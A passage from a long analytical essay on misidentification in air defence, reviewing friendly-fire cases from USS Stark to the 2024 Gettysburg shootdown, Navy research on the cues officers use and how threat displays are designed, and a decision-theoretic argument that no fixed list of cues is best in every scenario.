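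The crew also lacked the wider air picture because their battery did not have the communications equipment to receive it. Shukla adds that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area, and that a deliberate pause might have given the system time to correct its classification. His first point is about the base rate, or how common each kind of object is before anyone reads a cue. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had engaged nine ballistic missiles in the main campaign, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. The panel also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly.

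On 24 March, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar because he mistook its emissions for those of an Iraqi battery. He was misled by a radar lock, the same cue that should have alarmed the crew of *Stark*. On 2 April, a Patriot crew mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

### The right coordinates and the wrong building

A crew can misidentify a ground target solely by getting its location wrong. Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour at the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The charity counted 42 dead. According to the investigation that US Central Command released in April 2016, the crew believed they were attacking a Taliban-held building a few hundred metres away. The hospital was on the no-strike list, a register of protected places and their coordinates, but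 the crew had taken off early, before anyone loaded the list on the aircraft.

The gunship's crew had the coordinates of their intended target. But after evading what they took for a missile, they were farther from the city than planned, and the coordinates pointed their sensors at an open field. They searched nearby for a building that matched a spoken description and settled on the hospital. Later, from closer in, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description. About a minute before firing, they sent the position of the building in their sights to their headquarters. The staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the position matched an entry on it. A program could easily have compared the position with the list, without anyone having to interpret a blurred image. The list would still have had to be complete, and the warning would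 have had to reach the gunship in that last minute.

### A launcher that had lost north

On 8 January 2020, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation. Within about three minutes of take-off, an Iranian crew fired the first of two missiles at the Boeing 737, mistaking it for a cruise missile. All 176 people on board died. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it with north, so every bearing was off by 107 degrees. The airliner was leaving Tehran to the northwest but appeared to be flying northeast, toward the city.

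The finding deserves some caution because Iran's civil investigators depended on the Iranian military for it, and a Canadian forensic team that reported in 2021 criticised how little evidence Iran had offered for its account. Even if the finding is correct, it explains less than it first seems to, because rotating the whole picture around the launcher changes where an aircraft appears and its apparent heading, but not its range, altitude, speed or climb. The operator could still have seen an object climbing steadily, which would be odd for a cruise missile near its target. According to the Iranian report, he tried to notify his command centre, the message did not get through, and he fired without permission.

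Air traffic controllers knew about the flight and had cleared it to leave. Adding civil flight data to the launcher's screen would not have prevented the attack by itself, because the display was misaligned. The civil data would have shown the airliner in its true position, while the radar showed the same aircraft somewhere else. The operator would have seen a harmless airliner and, well away from it, an unexplained target. Civil data would have helped only if someone, or some program, had noticed that the airliner had no radar track of its own and suspected the alignment.

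### Returning jets that gave no reply

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornet fighters over the Red Sea at about 23:25 GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December local time). The jets were about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first missile hit one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement whose missiles and drones the ships had been fighting off that night. The US Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

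On Shukla's reading of it, the first launch came about a minute after *Gettysburg* detected the two tracks, and the second some 40 seconds after that. The first jet was doing 300 knots and passing 2,000 feet, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. That is slow, and rather high, for a cruise missile close to its target. The course was no help, since a returning jet and an attacking missile both head for the carrier. (Shukla misdates the report's release, so the figures that only he gives need some caution.)

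The jets appeared as "unknown" on the cruiser's screens. An encrypted Mode 5 reply would have identified them, and so would the position reports that aircraft send to ships over the Link 16 data network. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of IFF faults the crew had seen: old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and replies failed to match up with the tracks on the network that pools the ships' radar data. This last fault differs from the one on *Vincennes*, where a reply ended up beside the wrong track. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. But Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it returned just after 21:00, so the outage alone can't explain two unknown tracks more than two hours later.

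Shukla counts an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before, and five failures and resets in the last five hours. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The condition of the IFF equipment is therefore at least as important as its output. A track that does not reply deserves suspicion when IFF is working, because nearly every returning jet replies, but when IFF is broken, neither a jet nor a missile replies. A short on-screen warning that IFF had failed five times since the early evening would have shown the operators that a missing reply was little evidence of a missile.

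The crew also needed a list of the friendly aircraft still in the air, which no sensor supplies. They believed that every jet had landed, but on Shukla's timeline two defensive patrols, the tankers and a radar aircraft were still flying. The cruiser had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, TWZ reports, and its crew took no part in planning that day's strike. They had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defensive patrols. When commanders reassigned strike aircraft to air defence during the night, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

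The Navy's published summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists human failures, including poor group training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The investigators found that operators across the group had "sufficient information" and enough time to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

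These judgments are fair to the group as a whole, but they don't establish what the captain could see. At 23:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what the cruiser had called a missile. Almost five minutes passed before the officer supervising the battle ordered anyone to stop firing. Information on a colleague's screen is little help to an operator who has one minute, unless the colleague speaks up. The Navy has since treated the equipment as part of the problem. Officials told TWZ that the IFF fault had affected ships well beyond the cruisers and the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis system.

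### Kuwait in 2026

The US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service counts all three as friendly-fire losses. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attributes the incident to Kuwaiti forces, citing unnamed sources. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three.

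An Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, and the sky was crowded with aircraft, missiles and drones. Investigators were checking whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the American flight routes and whether the two sides could talk to each other. No one has publicly established which of these failed, so nobody can yet name the item that would have saved the jets. The damage suggested small missiles fired from behind. If the pilot used heat-seeking missiles, he may have been close enough to see his targets, and the case could resemble the Black Hawk case more than the Patriot cases.

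The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) carries an Associated Press account of the Army's review, which found that no radar had detected the drone. The attack itself was therefore not a misidentification, and no filter could have shown the soldiers the drone. About 20 minutes before it struck, loudspeakers had announced an "all clear" and the soldiers had taken off their protective gear. Whatever the reason for the announcement, "all clear" is a stronger claim than "no detections", which is the most that a radar can support.

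### The cases side by side

| Case | Assumed identity or intention | Item that would have corrected it | Did a sensor or a person have it? | Did the operator's display show it? | Cue that misled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Iraqi jet with no hostile intent | Its fire-control radar, locked on the ship | Yes | Yes, and the captain heard of it | The aircraft's nationality |
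| Black Hawks, 1994 | Iraqi Hind helicopters | Friendly IFF replies | Yes, on the AWACS; for a moment in the fighters | On the AWACS, but only for a moment in the fighters | Side-mounted fuel tanks; missing IFF replies |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | A friendly IFF reply | Probably not | No | Flight profile toward the battery |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Taliban-held building | A match with the no-strike list | Yes, at headquarters | No | A spoken description of the building |
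| Flight 752, 2020 | Cruise missile | Its true position, just after leaving the airport | Yes, at air traffic control | Only with a 107-degree error, on Iran's account | Apparent direction of approach |
| Super Hornets, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | A friendly reply or position report, or a warning that IFF was faulty | Yes, elsewhere in the group | No; the tracks read "unknown" | Missing IFF replies |
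| F-15Es, 2026 | Hostile aircraft | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Showing an altitude trend would probably have done harm in at least two of these cases. The Tornado and the Super Hornets were coming in to land, so they were descending toward the forces that fired on them. A downward arrow beside each track would have been accurate, but it would have strengthened the belief that a missile was approaching. An upward arrow would have been evidence that Flight 752 was not a threat, as it was for Flight 655, but an altitude trend would have been irrelevant at Kunduz.

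The usefulness of radar emissions varied just as much. A lock-on was the best evidence the crew of *Stark* had, but the F-16 pilot in 2003 fired at an allied battery because of its radar. The absence of emissions tells an operator little about an aircraft in the landing pattern. The Super Hornet crews, for example, had switched off their electronic-warfare equipment to land. A missing IFF reply misled the fighter pilots in 1994 and the cruiser's crew in 2024, but it was irrelevant in the case of *Stark* and, in the encrypted modes, in that of Flight 752. Looking directly at the target misled the F-15 pilots and the gunship's crew, although it seems the safest cue.

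The table also suggests that a better choice from the ship's or battery's own data would not have prevented most of these mistakes. In 1994, 2015, 2020 and 2024, somebody else had the decisive item, on a radar aircraft, at a headquarters, in an air traffic control centre or elsewhere in the carrier group. The Patriot crew of 2003 could not receive the wider picture. A filter can select only from the data it receives, so connecting it to the right sources may matter more than improving how it ranks that data. In two cases, the most useful thing to show would have been that the equipment was unreliable: the IFF set on *Gettysburg* and, if Iran's account is right, the misaligned launcher near Tehran. Lists of cues seldom include whether the sensor is working properly.

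### What failures leave out

Investigators examined these engagements because they went wrong. By the time of the *Gettysburg* incident, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times, and TWZ quotes an official saying that more than 30 warships took part in the fighting. Their crews must have identified many tracks correctly, some of them with poor data. Navies rarely publish such cases, so we don't know which cues the successful crews used, or how often the same cues were present when things went well.

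An item can be decisive in one case and still be a poor predictor across many, as the IFF faults on *Gettysburg* illustrate. If the count of eleven a day is right, the equipment failed more than 70 times in the week before the failure that mattered. Because those dozens of faults led to no shootdown, someone who studied the whole week, and not only the shootdown, would look for what else was different that night: the new watch, the belief that all the jets had landed and the attack earlier in the evening.

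Hindsight also makes the decisive item stand out more than it did at the time. Once we know that the helicopters were American, the momentary Mode 4 reply looks like clear evidence that they were friendly, but for the pilots it was followed by several seconds of contrary readings. Every entry in the table's third column has the same problem, since each names an item that points to an answer we already have. A fair test, which accident boards don't run, would give other operators all the readings that the original operator had, hide the outcome, and see whether they pick out the same item.

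The investigators' purposes also differ from a designer's. Military investigators mostly ask whether officers acted reasonably, and may not record what was on each screen. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and the US Navy blacked out much of its report on *Gettysburg*, including many of the conclusions. Air Force Times and Task & Purpose both report that the cruiser also tracked a third Super Hornet as a target that night but did not fire. Neither account explains why the same crew, with the same faulty equipment, did not launch a third time, which is an especially unfortunate omission for anyone designing a display.

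## What experienced air-defence officers look at

Accident investigations can't show which cues officers normally rely on. Researchers working for the US Navy therefore had experienced air-defence personnel assess aircraft, and recorded which cues the personnel used and in what order. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarised the studies, which Liebhaber and colleagues had carried out since 1999.

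The work grew out of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a research programme that the Navy began after the *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents. The programme had already produced a prototype display that ranked tracks by threat. Experienced personnel found the ranking too simple, so the researchers set out to learn how people ranked tracks themselves.

The researchers first analysed how officers reasoned, then ran experiments that included conflicting data, and then built a computer model of that reasoning. The participants averaged three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs in the combat information centres of Aegis ships, the rooms from which a crew fights. Earlier researchers had studied cues, but this group also measured how much a particular value, such as a given speed, raised or lowered an officer's sense of threat.

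### Eighteen cues

The studies produced a list of 18 cues. An officer typically used 6 to 13 of them to assess an aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early officers used it. The six cues that stood out come first in the table, in order of weight, and the other twelve follow alphabetically.

| Rank | Cue | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Origin | The country or place the track most likely came from |
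| 2 | IFF mode | Signals suggesting a friendly or perhaps neutral aircraft |
| 3 | Intelligence report | No definition published |
| 4 | Altitude | Approximate height, or a sign of change such as a climb |
| 5 | Airway | Closeness to a known commercial route |
| 6 | Radar signature | Emissions that usually show the type of radar on board |
| – | Closest point of approach | How near the track will pass if neither side changes course |
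| – | Coordinated activity | Communication with another track, or flying near one |
| – | Course | Heading, or whether the track is closing or opening |
| – | Land or water | Which of the two the track is flying over |
| – | Manoeuvres | Number of recent manoeuvres, or whether the track is following the ship |
| – | Number | How many aircraft are in the formation |
| – | Own support | Friendly ships or patrol aircraft nearby |
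| – | Range | Distance from the ship |
| – | Speed | Approximate airspeed, or a sign of change |
| – | Visibility | Distance in miles, or conditions such as haze |
| – | Weapon envelope | The track's position relative to the estimated reach of its weapons |
| – | Weapons carried | Whether the aircraft has weapons under its wings |

Speed is not among the six cues, which agrees with the record of Flight 655, where speed barely distinguished an airliner from an F-14. Altitude ranks fourth, but the list combines height and change in height into one cue. A designer therefore can't tell from the ranking whether officers wanted the current altitude or its trend, which is what the Navy most needed to know after *Vincennes*.

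The cues omit several items that mattered in real engagements: whether the aircraft answers radio warnings, whether the IFF equipment is working, and which friendly aircraft are returning. Perhaps the participants assumed their equipment was working, as the crew of *Gettysburg* seem to have done years later.

The weights also measure how much attention officers give each cue, which is different from how well the cue separates the possible identities. An officer may look at origin first because it is informative, because an instructor taught that order, or because the console makes it easy to find. Liebhaber and Feher acknowledge that the demands of the task may have produced the order.

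### The first guess and what follows from it

The officers consulted one set of cues when they thought a track was an airliner, and a different but overlapping set when they thought it was a tactical military aircraft. Each set is part of what the researchers called a template, which also includes the values the officer expects to see and a starting level of threat.

An officer's first guess determines what he or she looks at next. The participants read the cues in a fairly fixed order and apparently in groups: origin with IFF mode, then intelligence, altitude and airway, then radar signature. The better the readings fitted the template, the lower the threat rating. (For a suspected fighter, most of the threat rating presumably comes from the starting level.) A single mismatch among the six main cues was likely to change the rating, and the overall pattern of the data had less influence.

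Data that did not fit the template changed officers' ratings, but the researchers found no sign that it made them switch to the template for a different type of aircraft. In about 36 per cent of the cases with unexpected data, officers reconciled the data with the template, either by attributing it to another cause or by inferring an intention that would explain it. An officer who believes a track is an airliner might, for instance, blame a missing IFF reply on a broken transponder, or suppose that a sharp turn is meant to avoid a storm. In the other cases, officers gave no such explanation and apparently kept the template anyway.

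Keeping a first identification despite conflicting data is sometimes right, because sensors produce stray readings. An officer who dropped a correct identification at every odd reading would do worse than one who kept it. The habit is dangerous when the first guess is wrong, as it was on *Vincennes*, where a second IFF reading did not change the tactical information coordinator's mind. Liebhaber and Feher don't report how often their participants started from the right template, so we can't tell how much the habit hurt their performance.

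*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports similar behaviour among crews in the Navy's simulator. Some teams kept their first threat assessment through a whole scenario regardless of new information. Teams also mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered a climbing track as a descending one. Both errors resemble explanations offered for the false report on *Vincennes* that the aircraft was descending.

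Morrison and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of how officers assess a situation. In 87 per cent of exchanges of information, officers were matching events to something they had met before, and in 12 per cent they were building a story to explain what they saw. A display that supports only matching would help with most of these exchanges, but officers build stories when the data conflict, so the 12 per cent probably includes a large share of the cases in which someone might shoot down an airliner.

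### The threat-rating algorithm

The researchers turned their findings into a rule-based program that rates each track from 1 (low threat) to 7 (high threat). It works as follows:

1. The program starts with a template for the presumed type of aircraft, which supplies the cues to read, an expected range for each cue and a baseline threat rating.
2. It reads the six main cues and compares each reading with its expected range.
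3. A reading outside the range reduces the fit between the aircraft and the template by the weight of that cue.
4. Readings also move the threat rating up or down. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8.
5. If all six readings are as expected, the program stops.
6. If any reading is unexpected, the program goes on to the other cues in the template. Expected readings raise the fit again and unexpected ones lower it further. The program stops when the fit is back to 100 per cent or no cues are left.

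The adjustments in the fourth step came from officers' judgements of how threatening particular values were. The difference between 250 and 500 knots is 1.6 points, more than a quarter of the scale. Speed isn't one of the six main cues, so the program uses it only when something else differs from what is expected. It may then rate ordinary airliners as more threatening because of their speed. An Airbus cruising at 450 to 460 knots is much closer to 500 than to 250, and could receive much of the larger adjustment, depending on how the program treats the values in between.

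When a reading does not fit the template, the program searches for more evidence. The stopping rule ends that search once enough ordinary readings have offset the odd one, without the program ever trying the same readings against another template.

Flight 655 shows why this matters, although Liebhaber and Feher did not use it as a test and the expected ranges here are guesses. Suppose the program starts with a template for an Iranian F-14 and receives what the crew believed at 10:20. An origin at Bandar Abbas fits, because F-14s had recently moved there, and so do the Mode II reply and the intelligence warnings. A height of 6,000 feet and a position off the centre of the airway don't count against a fighter. Only the lack of radar emissions is unexpected. The program would go on to further cues, which show an aircraft closing on the ship at an unremarkable speed, and would probably restore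 the fit.

Correcting the IFF reply to Mode III might change little, since a fighter could also give that reply. But with the correct readings and an airliner template, the program would have found almost no mismatches. The result depends largely on which template is used first, and the studies did not examine how officers choose one.

### Agreement with 17 officers

To test the program, the researchers compared its ratings with those of 17 officers from one of the experiments, who averaged 2.9 years at sea in an air-defence role. The correlation was .708, on a scale where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together. The program's ratings also stayed within the range of the officers' disagreements.

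A correlation of .708 means that the two sets of ratings share about half of their variation, but the evidence for even that is weak. The reported p value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the ratings were unrelated, was .022. Ten data points would give that value, so the comparison probably covered about ten tracks. With ten tracks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly .14 to .93, so the true correlation could be very weak or very strong.

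A correlation is also unaffected by a constant error. If the program had rated every track two points too high, the correlation would have been the same, but the program would have shown a crew too many threats. The test was not fully independent either, because the ranking of the cues by importance came from the same report of experiments as the officers' ratings.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that the program reproduces the officers' judgement, not that their judgement is right. To measure accuracy, researchers would need tracks whose true identity they knew, and would have to count both kinds of error. Liebhaber and Feher come closest to this when they report that the program, like the officers, rated enemy tracks significantly higher than friendly ones. However, they give no separate figure for neutral aircraft, such as airliners.

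*Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* builds on this research and summarises the finding that officers did not change templates when data conflicted. A realistic simulation should reproduce a crew's mistakes, but a filter that reproduces them does not protect an operator from them.

Using machine learning for this job raises the same problem. *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026) proposes using it for both threat assessment and target assignment. A model trained on officers' ratings will probably reproduce their reluctance to change a hypothesis along with their skill. Training it on what each aircraft turned out to be would avoid this, but would require records of many real identifications, including the uneventful ones that navies rarely publish.

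### Seven windows for a warship

In 1992, long before the cue studies, Miller and colleagues interviewed air-defence officers for the Navy's programme about what they wanted to see, and proposed eight improvements to the display. Liebhaber and Feher list the four most relevant to threat assessment. Under these, the display would use base rates to show how typical an event is, let the operator compare alternative hypotheses, give each track's threat level with the reasons for it, and place relevant information near the track on the screen.

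For *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) interviewed seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers, who direct a ship's weapons and sensors on the captain's behalf. They averaged 18 years of service and almost four years in these posts. Rummel showed them pictures of seven proposed windows, most in several versions, and asked which they preferred and why.

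| Window | What it showed | How the officers responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | Events that crossed a threshold, such as a turn toward the ship | 75 per cent preferred one line per track, with earlier alerts a click away |
| Track profile | Graphs of altitude, speed and range over the past 12 minutes | They found altitude the most useful |
| Comparison to norms | The track's data beside the usual values for several types of aircraft | They wanted many cues at once, but some feared it would rule out the right type |
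| Template | The expected steps of an attack, for example, beside what the track had done | A quarter called it useless |
| Evidence lists | Evidence and assumptions for each possible intention | Most wanted the complete lists |
| Response manager | Planned actions and when to take them, with the rules of engagement | 80 per cent wanted the rules in a separate box |
| Priority list | Tracks in order of urgency, with the next action for each | They disagreed about how to rank the tracks |

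The track profile showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which no screen on *Vincennes* showed at a glance. Several officers wanted altitude plotted against range instead of time, because they plan around weapon ranges. One pointed out that the meaning of a descent may depend on the range. Another said that an airliner usually slows down as it descends, whereas an attacker would probably accelerate. An altitude trend arrow can't show how a descent relates to range or speed. The Navy's later prototype, which Morrison and colleagues describe, had both a plot of altitude against range and a trend arrow.

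The comparison with norms came in three versions. One was a graph of speed against altitude, with an outlined region for each type of aircraft. Another was a grid with eight cues down the side and aircraft types across the top, in which coloured squares showed how well each reading fitted each type. The third was a set of separate scales. The officers were split between the graph and the grid, and firmly rejected the scales.

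Because the grid tested one track against several types at once, it might have countered the habit of staying with a single template. The officers also saw dangers in it. Pilots do not always fly within the normal values, so a mismatch in one square could rule out the correct type. Ranges wide enough to include every pilot would not distinguish one type from another. One captain had tried a similar grid in training and found that "good guys could be shot" if the user followed it blindly.

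The Navy dropped this window from the next version of the prototype. According to Morrison and colleagues, officers in simulator trials didn't like it much or use it as the designers intended. Rummel's officers, who judged the idea from still pictures, had rated it about as highly as most of the other windows, which suggests that such ratings are a poor guide to what people will use.

The templates and evidence lists got the lowest ratings, partly because they dealt with an aircraft's intention. Several officers said they would first want to know what the aircraft was, that nobody could reliably tell an attack from harassment, and that the rules of engagement depended on identity. This is reasonable when the aircraft is unknown, but the crew of *Stark* knew the aircraft's identity and misjudged its intention.

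The officers were also wary of anything that made firing seem like a routine next step. The response manager put a tick beside each condition for engagement that the track had met, and several thought this could lead to premature fire. One explained that a crew may have good reason to hold fire even when every condition is met.

### The full list or the useful part

The evidence window also had a complete and a filtered version, to test how the officers felt about filtering. Both listed evidence for three possible intentions: attack, harassment, or an aircraft in distress. The complete version showed all the evidence for each intention, and the filtered version left out anything that appeared in all three lists. For example, the filtered version omitted the word "descending" if a descent was compatible with all three intentions.

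Likelihood ratios support this rule up to a point, because an observation that is equally probable under every hypothesis can't help anyone choose between them. But an item can appear in all three lists without being equally probable under each hypothesis. One officer noted that an attacker's acceleration looks different from that of an aircraft in distress. A filter that checks only for the word "accelerating" would remove that useful difference.

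Eleven officers compared the two versions, and nine preferred the complete lists. Rummel did not count this as statistically significant with so few people. The officers' main objection to the filtered version was that they could not check whether the system had considered everything. They didn't expect to check regularly, but they wanted to be able to. Officers who favoured the filtered lists said the shared items added nothing to the picture. Others proposed compromises, such as a switch between the versions, or dimming the shared items instead of removing them.

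The designers of the later prototype decided that it should not filter the data or process them extensively. Morrison and colleagues describe a window called Basis for Assessment, which listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, the information still missing, and the assumptions behind it. For instance, an operator might have to assume that a track carried a weapon to accept it as a threat. Seeing that assumption listed could prompt the crew to send a friendly aircraft to look.

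The prototype contained a filter despite this policy. A row of buttons along the bottom of the screen gave quick access to the highest-priority tracks, in an order set by a fairly simple algorithm. An officer could inspect all the evidence about a chosen track, but the algorithm strongly influenced which track the officer chose.

### Three ways to use one screen

Rummel asked eleven of the officers how they would use the complete display, and no two described the same routine. He sorted them into three groups:

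- Five analysts would study the data about a track first, and then turn to its priority and the planned response.
- Three "validaters" would begin with the system's priority list and suggested response, and then check the evidence behind them.
- Three reluctant users would hardly use the display, mostly because it concentrated on one track and could distract them from the wider picture.

One of the analysts said he would go straight to the comparison with norms after an alert, because his first question was what the aircraft was. A validator would look up the recommended action and then check whether the system's evidence supported his own decision. A reluctant captain thought he would have no time to read the display in an emergency and would not need it otherwise.

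Their jobs don't explain the differences, since each group contained both commanding officers and tactical action officers. Time pressure also affected officers differently. For a fast-approaching track, one analyst would concentrate on the alerts and planned responses, and one validator might not look at the display at all. Others expected to follow the same routine for fast and slow tracks.

The officers described how they imagined they would behave, and eleven people are too few to show how common each style is. Rummel also thought that whether an officer analyses or validates might depend on trust, the time available and the ambiguity of the situation, in which case one officer could do both. Even so, when time runs out, an officer who analyses may have read the evidence without reaching a decision. One who validates has a recommendation but has not yet seen the reasons for it, and is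 therefore more exposed to automation bias.

Many of the officers wanted to set up the display themselves before a mission, including the alert thresholds and the normal values for each type of aircraft. One of the reluctant users, a commanding officer, would instead give the detailed windows to others on the team and concentrate on the priority list himself.

### The Threat Window

In 2002 Liebhaber and Feher used the cue studies and the earlier interviews to design a display they called the Threat Window. When the operator selects a track, the window opens beside it on the map. The small version shows the track number, aircraft type, bearing and a graph of the threat rating over time. It also lists any earlier track numbers for the same aircraft, which could have helped on *Vincennes* if Captain Rogers really was asking about an old track number.

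The expanded version lists all the cues in order of weight, with the current readings in the middle. Bars show how much each reading raises (left) or lowers (right) the threat rating, so the operator can see when the cues conflict. The rating appears as high, medium or low because the officers the researchers consulted thought a number would look more precise than it was.

A complete list should discourage operators from relying on a few cues, but the window also dims the twelve cues that officers use less. Liebhaber and Feher conceded that listing the cues in the officers' preferred order would not stop them from relying on the first few. They hoped that the bars would help, but had not tested this. Officers had commented on versions of the window, but nobody had measured whether it improved their decisions.

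Two of the 1992 recommendations, base rates and the comparison of alternative hypotheses, are missing from the design. The window shows the evidence for and against a single rating. An operator who has mistaken an airliner for a fighter could see that some readings lower the threat rating, but not how much better the same readings fit an airliner.

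## Why no fixed list of items is best in every scenario

The Threat Window lists its cues in the same order for every aircraft, based on officers' habits. Decision theory ranks cues by how much each would improve the decision at hand. This ranking changes between scenarios, and the most useful cue in one can be useless in another.

### What an item is worth

To compare items, we need a number for how bad each outcome is, called its loss. The expected loss of an action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The value of an item is how much it reduces expected loss by changing the decision.

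An item that can't change the decision is worth nothing. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013), which dates from 1995, applied this idea to the screens on which NASA's flight engineers watched the Space Shuttle's engines. Its measure assigns zero value to revealing a reading if the engineer's best action stays the same.

The calculation needs two formulas. One is Bayes' rule in odds form:

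> odds of hostile after a reading = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the aircraft is hostile divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The other formula gives the expected loss of each action:

> loss from firing = probability not hostile × cost of hitting a harmless aircraft
>
> loss from holding fire = probability hostile × cost of missing an attacker

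The operator should take the action with the smaller expected loss. To value an item, we find that loss for each reading the item could give, weight it by how often the reading occurs, and add up the results. The item's value is the expected loss without it minus this total. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* and point out that the value can't be negative for someone who uses the item perfectly, because that person could always ignore it.

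### Two scenarios and one slot

Suppose a display has room for only one of two items about an unidentified aircraft: whether it is sending a civil IFF code or whether it is descending. Of the aircraft in the area, 30 per cent are hostile and the rest are civil, and each kind of error counts as a loss of 1. (These figures are invented.) Without either item, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 for firing and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for holding fire, so the operator should hold fire.

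In Scenario A, 95 per cent of civil aircraft and 10 per cent of hostile ones send a civil code. Forty per cent of civil aircraft and 60 per cent of hostile ones descend.

In Scenario B, the enemy imitates airliners. Civil aircraft still send a civil code 95 per cent of the time, but hostile aircraft now do so 90 per cent of the time. The ship is also far from any airport, so only 10 per cent of civil aircraft are descending, compared with 90 per cent of hostile aircraft.

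The table shows what happens to 1,000 aircraft in each scenario, of which 700 are civil and 300 hostile.

| Scenario and reading | Civil | Hostile | Likelihood ratio | Probability hostile | Better action | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: civil code | 665 | 30 | 0.11 | 4% | Hold | 30 |
| A: no civil code | 35 | 270 | 18 | 89% | Fire | 35 |
| A: descending | 280 | 180 | 1.5 | 39% | Hold | 180 |
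| A: not descending | 420 | 120 | 0.67 | 22% | Hold | 120 |
| B: civil code | 665 | 270 | 0.95 | 29% | Hold | 270 |
| B: no civil code | 35 | 30 | 2 | 46% | Hold | 30 |
| B: descending | 70 | 270 | 9 | 79% | Fire | 70 |
| B: not descending | 630 | 30 | 0.11 | 5% | Hold | 30 |

In Scenario A, 35 of the 700 civil aircraft (5 per cent) and 270 of the 300 hostile ones (90 per cent) send no civil code. A missing code therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises the odds that an aircraft is hostile from 0.43 to 7.7, a probability of 89 per cent. Firing on all 305 aircraft that send no code would be wrong 35 times and holding fire would be wrong 270 times, so the operator fires.

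Adding up the errors gives the expected loss with each item on the display:

- In Scenario A, the IFF code leaves 30 + 35 = 65 errors per 1,000 aircraft, a loss of 0.065. It saves 0.235.
- In Scenario A, descent leaves 180 + 120 = 300 errors, a loss of 0.30. It saves nothing.
- In Scenario B, the IFF code leaves 270 + 30 = 300 errors, a loss of 0.30. It saves nothing.
- In Scenario B, descent leaves 70 + 30 = 100 errors, a loss of 0.10. It saves 0.20.

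In Scenario A, a descent raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 30 to 39 per cent. The operator should hold fire at either probability, so knowing about the descent doesn't change what the operator should do.

The missing civil code is strong evidence in Scenario A only because nearly every harmless aircraft there sends one. If friendly fighters without civil codes were flying in the same area, the likelihood ratio would fall, and a rule to fire on every aircraft without a code would target those fighters too.

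### The argument and its premises

The example is one instance of a general argument with four premises:

1. An item deserves a place on the display only if it lowers the expected loss.
2. How much it lowers the loss depends on the base rate, enemy imitation, sensor faults, what the operator already knows, the costs of the two errors and the time left.
3. These conditions differ enough between scenarios to change which items are most valuable.
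4. The operator can't read everything in the time available.

If all four hold, no single list is best in every scenario. The argument would fail if changing conditions raised or lowered the value of every item together, because the ranking would stay the same and so would the best list. We can check whether this happens by changing the conditions in the example one at a time.

If only 1 per cent of the aircraft in Scenario A are hostile, instead of 30 per cent, a missing civil code raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile to just 15 per cent. The operator should then hold fire whatever the IFF reading is, so showing that reading saves nothing, down from 0.235.

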